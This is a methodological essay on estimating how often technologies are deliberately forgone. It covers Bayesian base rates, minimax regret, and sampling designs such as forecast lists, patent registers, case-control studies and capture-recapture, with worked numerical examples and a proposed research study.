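Suppose a forecaster does not know which row of the first table is closest to the truth, and so accepts any base rate from 3% to 36%. The forecaster then finds evidence that is three times as likely if restraint will fail as if it will succeed. Odds of 3 to 97 become 1 to 97, or about 1%. Odds of 36 to 64 become 12 to 64, or about 16%. The next table shows the results for other evidence as well.

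| Base rate | Evidence 3 times likelier under failure | Evidence 3 times likelier under restraint | Evidence 32 times likelier under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 78% |
| 36% | 16% | 63% | 95% |

The evidence moves every forecast in the same direction, but in every column the odds in the bottom row are still about 18 times those in the top row. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of a case can reach very different forecasts because they started with different base rates.

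A forecaster can produce a single number by weighting the base rates. With equal weights on 3% and 36%, the forecast starts at 19.5% and falls to 7.5% after the unfavourable evidence. With three times as much weight on the lower rate, it starts at 11% and falls to 4%. These figures look more precise than a range from 1% to 16%, but they depend on weights the forecaster had to choose without data.

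Evidence about a case often points in both directions. Carlsmith notes that advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage over it. But he expects restraint to be hard to sustain for decades, because many actors could develop AI unsafely and a change of political leaders could take a country out of an agreement. Jeffrey Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop existing technologies from spreading. This favours restraint for technologies nobody has built yet.

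To use such a feature in Bayes' rule, a forecaster has to estimate how much more common it is when restraint fails than when it succeeds. Incomplete lists may be more useful for this than for the base rate. If rivals were racing to build 30% of the built technologies on a list and 10% of the forgone ones, the feature is three times as common when restraint fails. Missing cases don't distort this ratio if rivalry has no effect on whether a case gets recorded, but it probably does have an effect, since a race between states tends to produce more documents and attract more historians. The forecaster also has to avoid counting rivalry twice, which would happen if the base rate already came from technologies that rivals were racing to build.

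A decision does not always require a narrower range. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule for choices under this kind of uncertainty. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best available result, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a government can spend $50 million on training inspectors, who will be worth $1 billion if countries agree to hold back a technology and nothing otherwise. If the chance of an agreement is 1%, the inspectors are worth $10 million on average, and the regret from training them is $40 million. If the chance is 16%, they are worth $160 million on average, and the regret from not training them is $110 million. The rule therefore favours training them. If the range ran only from 1% to 8%, the largest regret from not training them would be $30 million, and the rule would favour saving the money.

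## Sampling methods that supply a denominator

To narrow the bounds on R, a compiler needs data on both built and forgone technologies, collected in a way that doesn't favour either kind. A compiler could adapt at least five methods that researchers in other fields have used on similar problems. These start from old forecasts, groups of capable actors, official registers, a sample of built technologies to compare with forgone ones, or two overlapping lists.

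### Old lists of forecasts

*The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Such a list is useful because the entries were chosen before anyone knew which would be built. A researcher would take every entry, find out which technologies now exist, and investigate why the others do not.

The first part of this work has been done for Kahn and Wiener's list. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of experts rated the 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the procedure. Eight judges scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, 3 that it had not arrived yet, and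 4 or 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

The best scores went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. The worst went to two forecasts of human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and inexpensive missile defence.

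The figure of 45% is approximate. A forecast that four judges rated 1 and the other four rated 3 counted as accurate, although half the panel thought the innovation had not arrived. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, but the shortfall does not measure how many people chose to forgo. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were probably hugely overconfident, although they wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict the future. He notes that untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time. Forecasting technology decades ahead is probably harder than answering such questions.

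Albright's scale can't separate restraint from failure either, because a technology that somebody banned and one that nobody could make might both score 4. An innovation belongs in F only if it was feasible by 2000, someone stood to gain from it, and someone who could have built or allowed it decided against it. A compiler would have to check all three conditions for each of the roughly 55 missing innovations.

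The compiler would probably exclude human hibernation as infeasible. Nuclear excavation is harder to classify. AI Impacts lists nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case of resisted temptation, but has not investigated it. Both superpowers carried out such explosions and later stopped, so the compiler would need to know how much cost, fallout and public opposition each contributed to their stopping. The superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defence looks like restraint, but engineers may not have been able to build the cheap and reasonably effective system that Kahn and Wiener had predicted.

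R depends heavily on how the missing innovations are coded. With 45 innovations built, R is 10% if 5 of the 55 missing ones are coded as restraint, and 25% if 15 are. Even perfect coding would leave considerable uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 50 runs from about 3% to 22%. The compiler should also calculate R without innovations that nobody had reason to stop, such as satellite television.

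Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in which rising capabilities and falling costs reinforce each other. If such trends separate successful forecasts from failed ones, many of the missing innovations may have stayed too expensive. A compiler should therefore check costs before looking for a decision to hold back. According to his abstract, Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields, including defence and health, which leaves about 11 forecasts per field, too few for separate rates.

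Forecast lists leave out technologies that people gave up before the forecasters wrote. The American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes had ended by 1958, for example, so a list from 1967 would be unlikely to include such weapons. Forecasters also have no reason to call a technology very likely if they expect governments to ban it, and leaving such technologies off the list would make R too low. Kahn and Wiener's second list, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities", may have less of this problem, because the odds they gave imply that each had a chance of between 17% and 83%.

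### Groups of capable actors

A compiler can also start with everyone who was able to build a technology and count how many did. For nuclear weapons, the group might be all states that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The compiler would write down a test of capability, apply it to every state in every year, and record when a state started a weapons programme. This method would include states that could have built a bomb but never considered it, which Maas's count of national programmes leaves out.

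Suppose 20 states were capable for 30 years and three of them started programmes. Then 85% of capable states held back throughout, and each state's chance of starting a programme was about 0.5% a year. A forecaster concerned with the next five years needs the annual rate.

Political scientists who study war have a very well-defined denominator. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, counted every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of their 303,814 observations, 1,042 (0.34%) were pairs at war. Anyone can check a count like this, but many of the pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, had no realistic chance of fighting. If only a tenth of the observations involved countries that could plausibly have fought, and all the wars were among them, the rate would be 3.4%. King and Zeng consider it reasonable to study only the relevant pairs,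 but point out that this changes the question. A compiler who leaves out states with no reason to want a bomb changes the question in the same way.

The denominator is harder to define when restraint takes two parties. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms agreements, which are rare even though they could leave both sides better off. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspection can reveal secrets that help the other side attack. No agreement is possible if one state needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow. Their model excludes states that would not arm even without an agreement, which has the same effect as counting only tempted actors.

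Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases: the dispute over Iraq's weapons, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. But that is a share of military spending, so it is little help in estimating how often states that could have made an agreement did so. Estimating that rate would require counting the opportunities, and the result depends on what counts as one. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could keep track of, but not armies or air forces. The success rate is one in three if each branch of the armed forces counts as one opportunity, and different if each type of ship or aircraft counts separately.

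Even with a clear denominator, a compiler has to know what each actor did, and secrecy can hide restraint as well as building. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing. A compiler who trusted that conclusion would have put Iraq in B.

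The more precisely a compiler defines the group, the fewer cases the resulting rate applies to. For example, the rate at which states that can make nuclear weapons forgo them is very weak evidence of how often companies that can edit genes forgo doing so.

### Registers of proposals and refusals

Ethics boards, funding agencies and patent offices record applications before anyone knows their outcome. A researcher who takes every application from one year therefore gets both the proposals that went ahead and those that did not from the same files.

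The compiler must then find out why each refused proposal failed. An ethics board may turn down a badly designed study that would have harmed nobody, and a funding agency may run out of money. Applicants can also take a refused proposal elsewhere. Suppose a board receives 500 applications and refuses 40, 10 of them over possible harm to outsiders. The other 30 refusals are excluded because concern about harm did not cause them. If four of the 10 projects refused over harm go ahead elsewhere, six are forgone. If all 460 approved projects also go ahead, R is 6 out of 470, or 1.3%. But the register omits projects whose supporters expected a refusal and never applied.

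Patents are easier to study because patent offices publish most applications. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of inventors in Europe, Israel, the United States and Japan about applications to the European Patent Office dated 2003 to 2005. The main analysis covers about 8,100 granted or pending patents from private firms. By the time of the survey, between 2009 and 2011, firms had used 60.6% of these inventions in products or processes, licensed or sold them, or started new companies with them. Another 26.3% were unused, and blocking competitors was an important purpose of these patents. Torrisi and colleagues call the remaining 13.1% "sleeping" patents, which were unused and not meant mainly to block anyone.

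Unused patents were most common in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where they made up nearly half of all patents. Large firms left more patents unused than smaller ones did. Owners may leave a patent unused because they can't turn the invention into a product or find a buyer, or because they are waiting for better market conditions.

Blocking patents make up about two thirds of the unused patents, but this explains less about why inventions go unused than it seems to, because inventors also rated blocking as important for 67% of all patents. The wish to block competitors was therefore about as common among owners of used patents as among owners of unused ones.

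Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016), in *The fate of patented inventions*, asked American inventors about "triadic" patents, which cover the United States, Europe and Japan. Owners had commercialised 55% of them. Another 17% were unused at least partly to pre-empt competitors, but only 3% of all the patents served only that purpose. Failed patents were more common in the survey than patents left unused for pre-emption.

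Neither survey measures restraint out of caution. None of the reasons for patenting that Torrisi and colleagues report is a worry about harm. A firm that shelves an invention to protect its existing product keeps it from the public for a time, which might count as forgoing it under the wide definition, but not under the definition that requires concern for others. A new survey could ask owners whether possible harm affected their decision. If it was decisive for 2% of the unused inventions, there would be about 8 such cases for every 606 inventions in use, and R would be 1.3%.

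The survey by Torrisi and colleagues also had gaps that a new survey would need to avoid. Only 20% of the inventors replied. Missing and "don't know" answers about use then reduced the sample from 18,628 to 11,290, although a statistical test found no evidence of a pattern in the missing answers. The main analysis excluded rejected and withdrawn applications. Owners who give up an invention can stop paying the fees and let the application lapse, so the exclusion may have removed some of the clearest cases of abandonment.

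Patents are also a poor counting unit, because the number per product varies widely. A company that cancels one phone might leave hundreds of patents unused, while one that gives up a pesticide might leave two.

### Case-control sampling

Medical researchers who study a rare disease can save time by comparing patients who already have it (cases) with a sample of people who don't (controls). King and Zeng recommend this design for rare political events such as wars. Researchers collect all the events they can find and a small random sample of non-events, which can save as much as 99% of the variable cost of gathering data.

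The cases would be forgone technologies, and the controls would be technologies that were built. The compiler records the same features for both and looks for differences. Each additional control adds less information than the last, so King and Zeng say researchers will rarely want more than about two to five controls per case. They suggest starting with equal numbers of cases and controls, then adding controls until the results are precise enough.

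Suppose a researcher wants to use a sample of 50 forgone technologies and 150 built ones to test Sandberg's suggestion that bans work better when there is a single point of decision.

| | Forgone | Built |
|---|---|---|
| One authority could stop it | 30 | 30 |
| No single authority could stop it | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

The odds of restraint are 30 to 30 where one authority could stop the technology and 20 to 120 where none could, so the odds ratio is 6. Unlike a list of forgone technologies alone, this sample can show whether a feature is associated with restraint.

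A case-control sample can't show how common restraint is, because the compiler sets the share of forgone technologies in it by choosing the number of controls per case. That share is a quarter with three controls per case and would be a sixth with five, while the odds ratio would stay about the same.

If the true rate in the whole population is known from another source, the compiler can correct the odds:

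true odds = sample odds × [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − s) / s]

where s is the share of forgone technologies in the sample, here 0.25. This is equivalent to what King and Zeng call prior correction. The next table applies it with three different values of R.

| R in the population | Chance of restraint with one authority | Chance without | Ratio of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 5.9 |
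| 10% | 25% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 56% | 18% | 3.2 |

The same 200 technologies fit every row of the table. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating Risk and Rate Levels, Ratios, and Differences in Case-Control Studies*, explain that the classic design can't yield probabilities unless researchers know how common the event is in the population. Without that information, it can yield a ratio of probabilities only if the event is rare. In the table, the odds ratio of 6 is close to the ratio of probabilities when R is 1%, but nearly twice it when R is 30%.

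The method also fails if the cases and controls come from different sources. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans. The patients have also sought medical help and found the right specialist, so a study might mistake a cause of going to hospital for a cause of cancer. A compiler who took forgone technologies from histories of arms control and built ones from Wikipedia would have the same problem. Government involvement would seem to cause restraint because histories of arms control cover technologies that governments were involved with.

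King and Zeng suggest choosing as controls people who took the same liver test and turned out not to have the disease. For technologies, the equivalent would be proposals that went to the same committee and won approval. The results would then apply only to technologies that reach such a committee.

Compilers can also match each forgone technology to a built one from the same field and decade. Matching removes differences between fields and decades, but the study then cannot show whether the field or decade affected restraint.

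Logistic regression, the standard statistical model, introduces a further error when there are very few events, because it underestimates how likely they are. King and Zeng provide a correction and an approximate formula for the error in a simple version of the model. For 5 forgone technologies among 1,000, the formula implies that the estimated odds would be about 10% too low. An error of this size matters little compared with the uncertainty about R.

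### Capture-recapture

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. The estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. Two lists of forgone technologies can take the place of the two catches.

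Maas has about 160 candidate cases and AI Impacts has 14. Suppose, for illustration, that the two lists share 10 entries. The estimated total, N, is then 160 × 14 / 10, or 224. Together the lists would contain 164 different cases, so about 60 would be missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because the second list is short. If its 14 entries were a random sample of all cases, the first list could plausibly contain from 42% to 92% of all cases, which puts N between about 175 and 380.

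The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. Maas has shared his list in several online discussions, including with people working on related questions, so later compilers may have taken entries from it. Copying raises m and makes N too low. Suppose the compilers of the second list had found nine cases themselves, five of which were also on the first list, and then copied another five from the first. Using only the nine independent entries, the estimate would be 160 × 9 / 5, or 288, instead of 224. Two compilers who read the same books will also produce too much overlap, even if they never see each other's lists.

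Differences in record probability have a similar effect. In the earlier example of 100 abandoned ideas, two compilers working independently would each find about 16. About nine would be on both lists, mostly programmes, which are the easiest to find. The formula would then give an estimate of about 28 instead of 100. Cases that left no record could never appear on either list, so adding a thousand of them would not change the estimate.

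Some errors make N too high. If one compiler searches military archives and the other searches medical journals, their lists will share few cases even if both searches are thorough. The lists may also describe the same case at different levels of detail. AI Impacts has a single entry for "various weapons" that some countries gave up at some times, which could match many of Maas's entries or none. If a strict matching rule cut the overlap from 10 to 5, N would double to 448.

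This calculation estimates only F, and the estimate includes any false cases that the compilers would accept. To get a rate, a compiler would also need two lists of built technologies. If the first were the historical tech tree, with 1,550 entries, and the second had 500 entries, 310 of them also on the tree, B would be 2,500. With F at 224, R would be 8.2%. The result would mean little unless all four lists used the same counting unit.

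### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast lists | Predictions with clear wording and dates | R among technologies that forecasters expected | Omits what they did not know about or expected people to refuse |
| Capable actors | A test of capability for each actor | How often those actors hold back from one technology | Says little about other technologies |
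| Registers | All applications, with reasons and follow-up | R among formal proposals | Omits ideas that nobody submitted |
| Case-control sampling | Forgone and built technologies from the same source | Which features go with restraint | Needs R from another source |
| Capture-recapture | Two independent lists with the same units | The number of cases that both lists missed | Can't count cases that left no record |

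Forecast lists are the best starting point for a general base rate, because they cover many kinds of technology and someone else has already set the denominator. The other methods can help with parts of the work.

### A study that could be done

A research team could begin with a pilot on Kahn and Wiener's 125 innovations and then extend it to about 600 forecasts from several countries and decades. If two people spent four hours each on every forecast, the full study would take 4,800 hours, or about three years of work for one person.

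1. Choose the forecast lists before looking at what happened to the technologies. Include lists by military planners, companies and critics of technology, and keep every entry that is clear enough to check.
2. Write down the definition of "forgone", the counting unit, the smallest gain that counts as tempting and the end date. Publish these rules before coding begins.
3. Have two people decide independently whether each technology arrived by the end date, and record how often they disagree.
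4. For each technology that did not arrive, give documents from before the decision to coders who have not been told the outcome. Ask them whether it was feasible and who stood to gain from it. They may recognise famous cases, so they should say when they do.
5. Have two other teams search separately for evidence that somebody decided against the technology. Use their overlap to estimate how many documented decisions both teams missed.
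6. Calculate R with the doubtful cases counted each way, and repeat the calculation for technologies that somebody had reason to stop.
7. Compare the forgone technologies with a random sample of built ones from the same lists, to see which features go with restraint.

Suppose people had built 270 of the 600 technologies, the coders had classified 240 as infeasible or unwanted and 30 as forgone, and the other 60 were unbuilt for unclear reasons. If none of the 60 was forgone, R would be 30 out of 300, or 10%. If all of them were, it would be 90 out of 360, or 25%. Comparing the two search teams' findings could show whether more work in the archives was worthwhile. If one team had found 24 of the 30 decisions and the other 20, with 16 in common, the formula would give an estimated total of 24 × 20 / 16, or 30. Together the teams would have found 28, so they would expect to have missed about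 two.

The comparison in the last step would avoid the main weakness of an ordinary case-control study, because the full set of forecasts would supply the R needed for the correction. With 30 forgone technologies, the team could study 90 of the 270 built ones in detail. The team should make this comparison only after the first six steps, because a feature that seems to explain restraint might influence how the coders classify doubtful cases.
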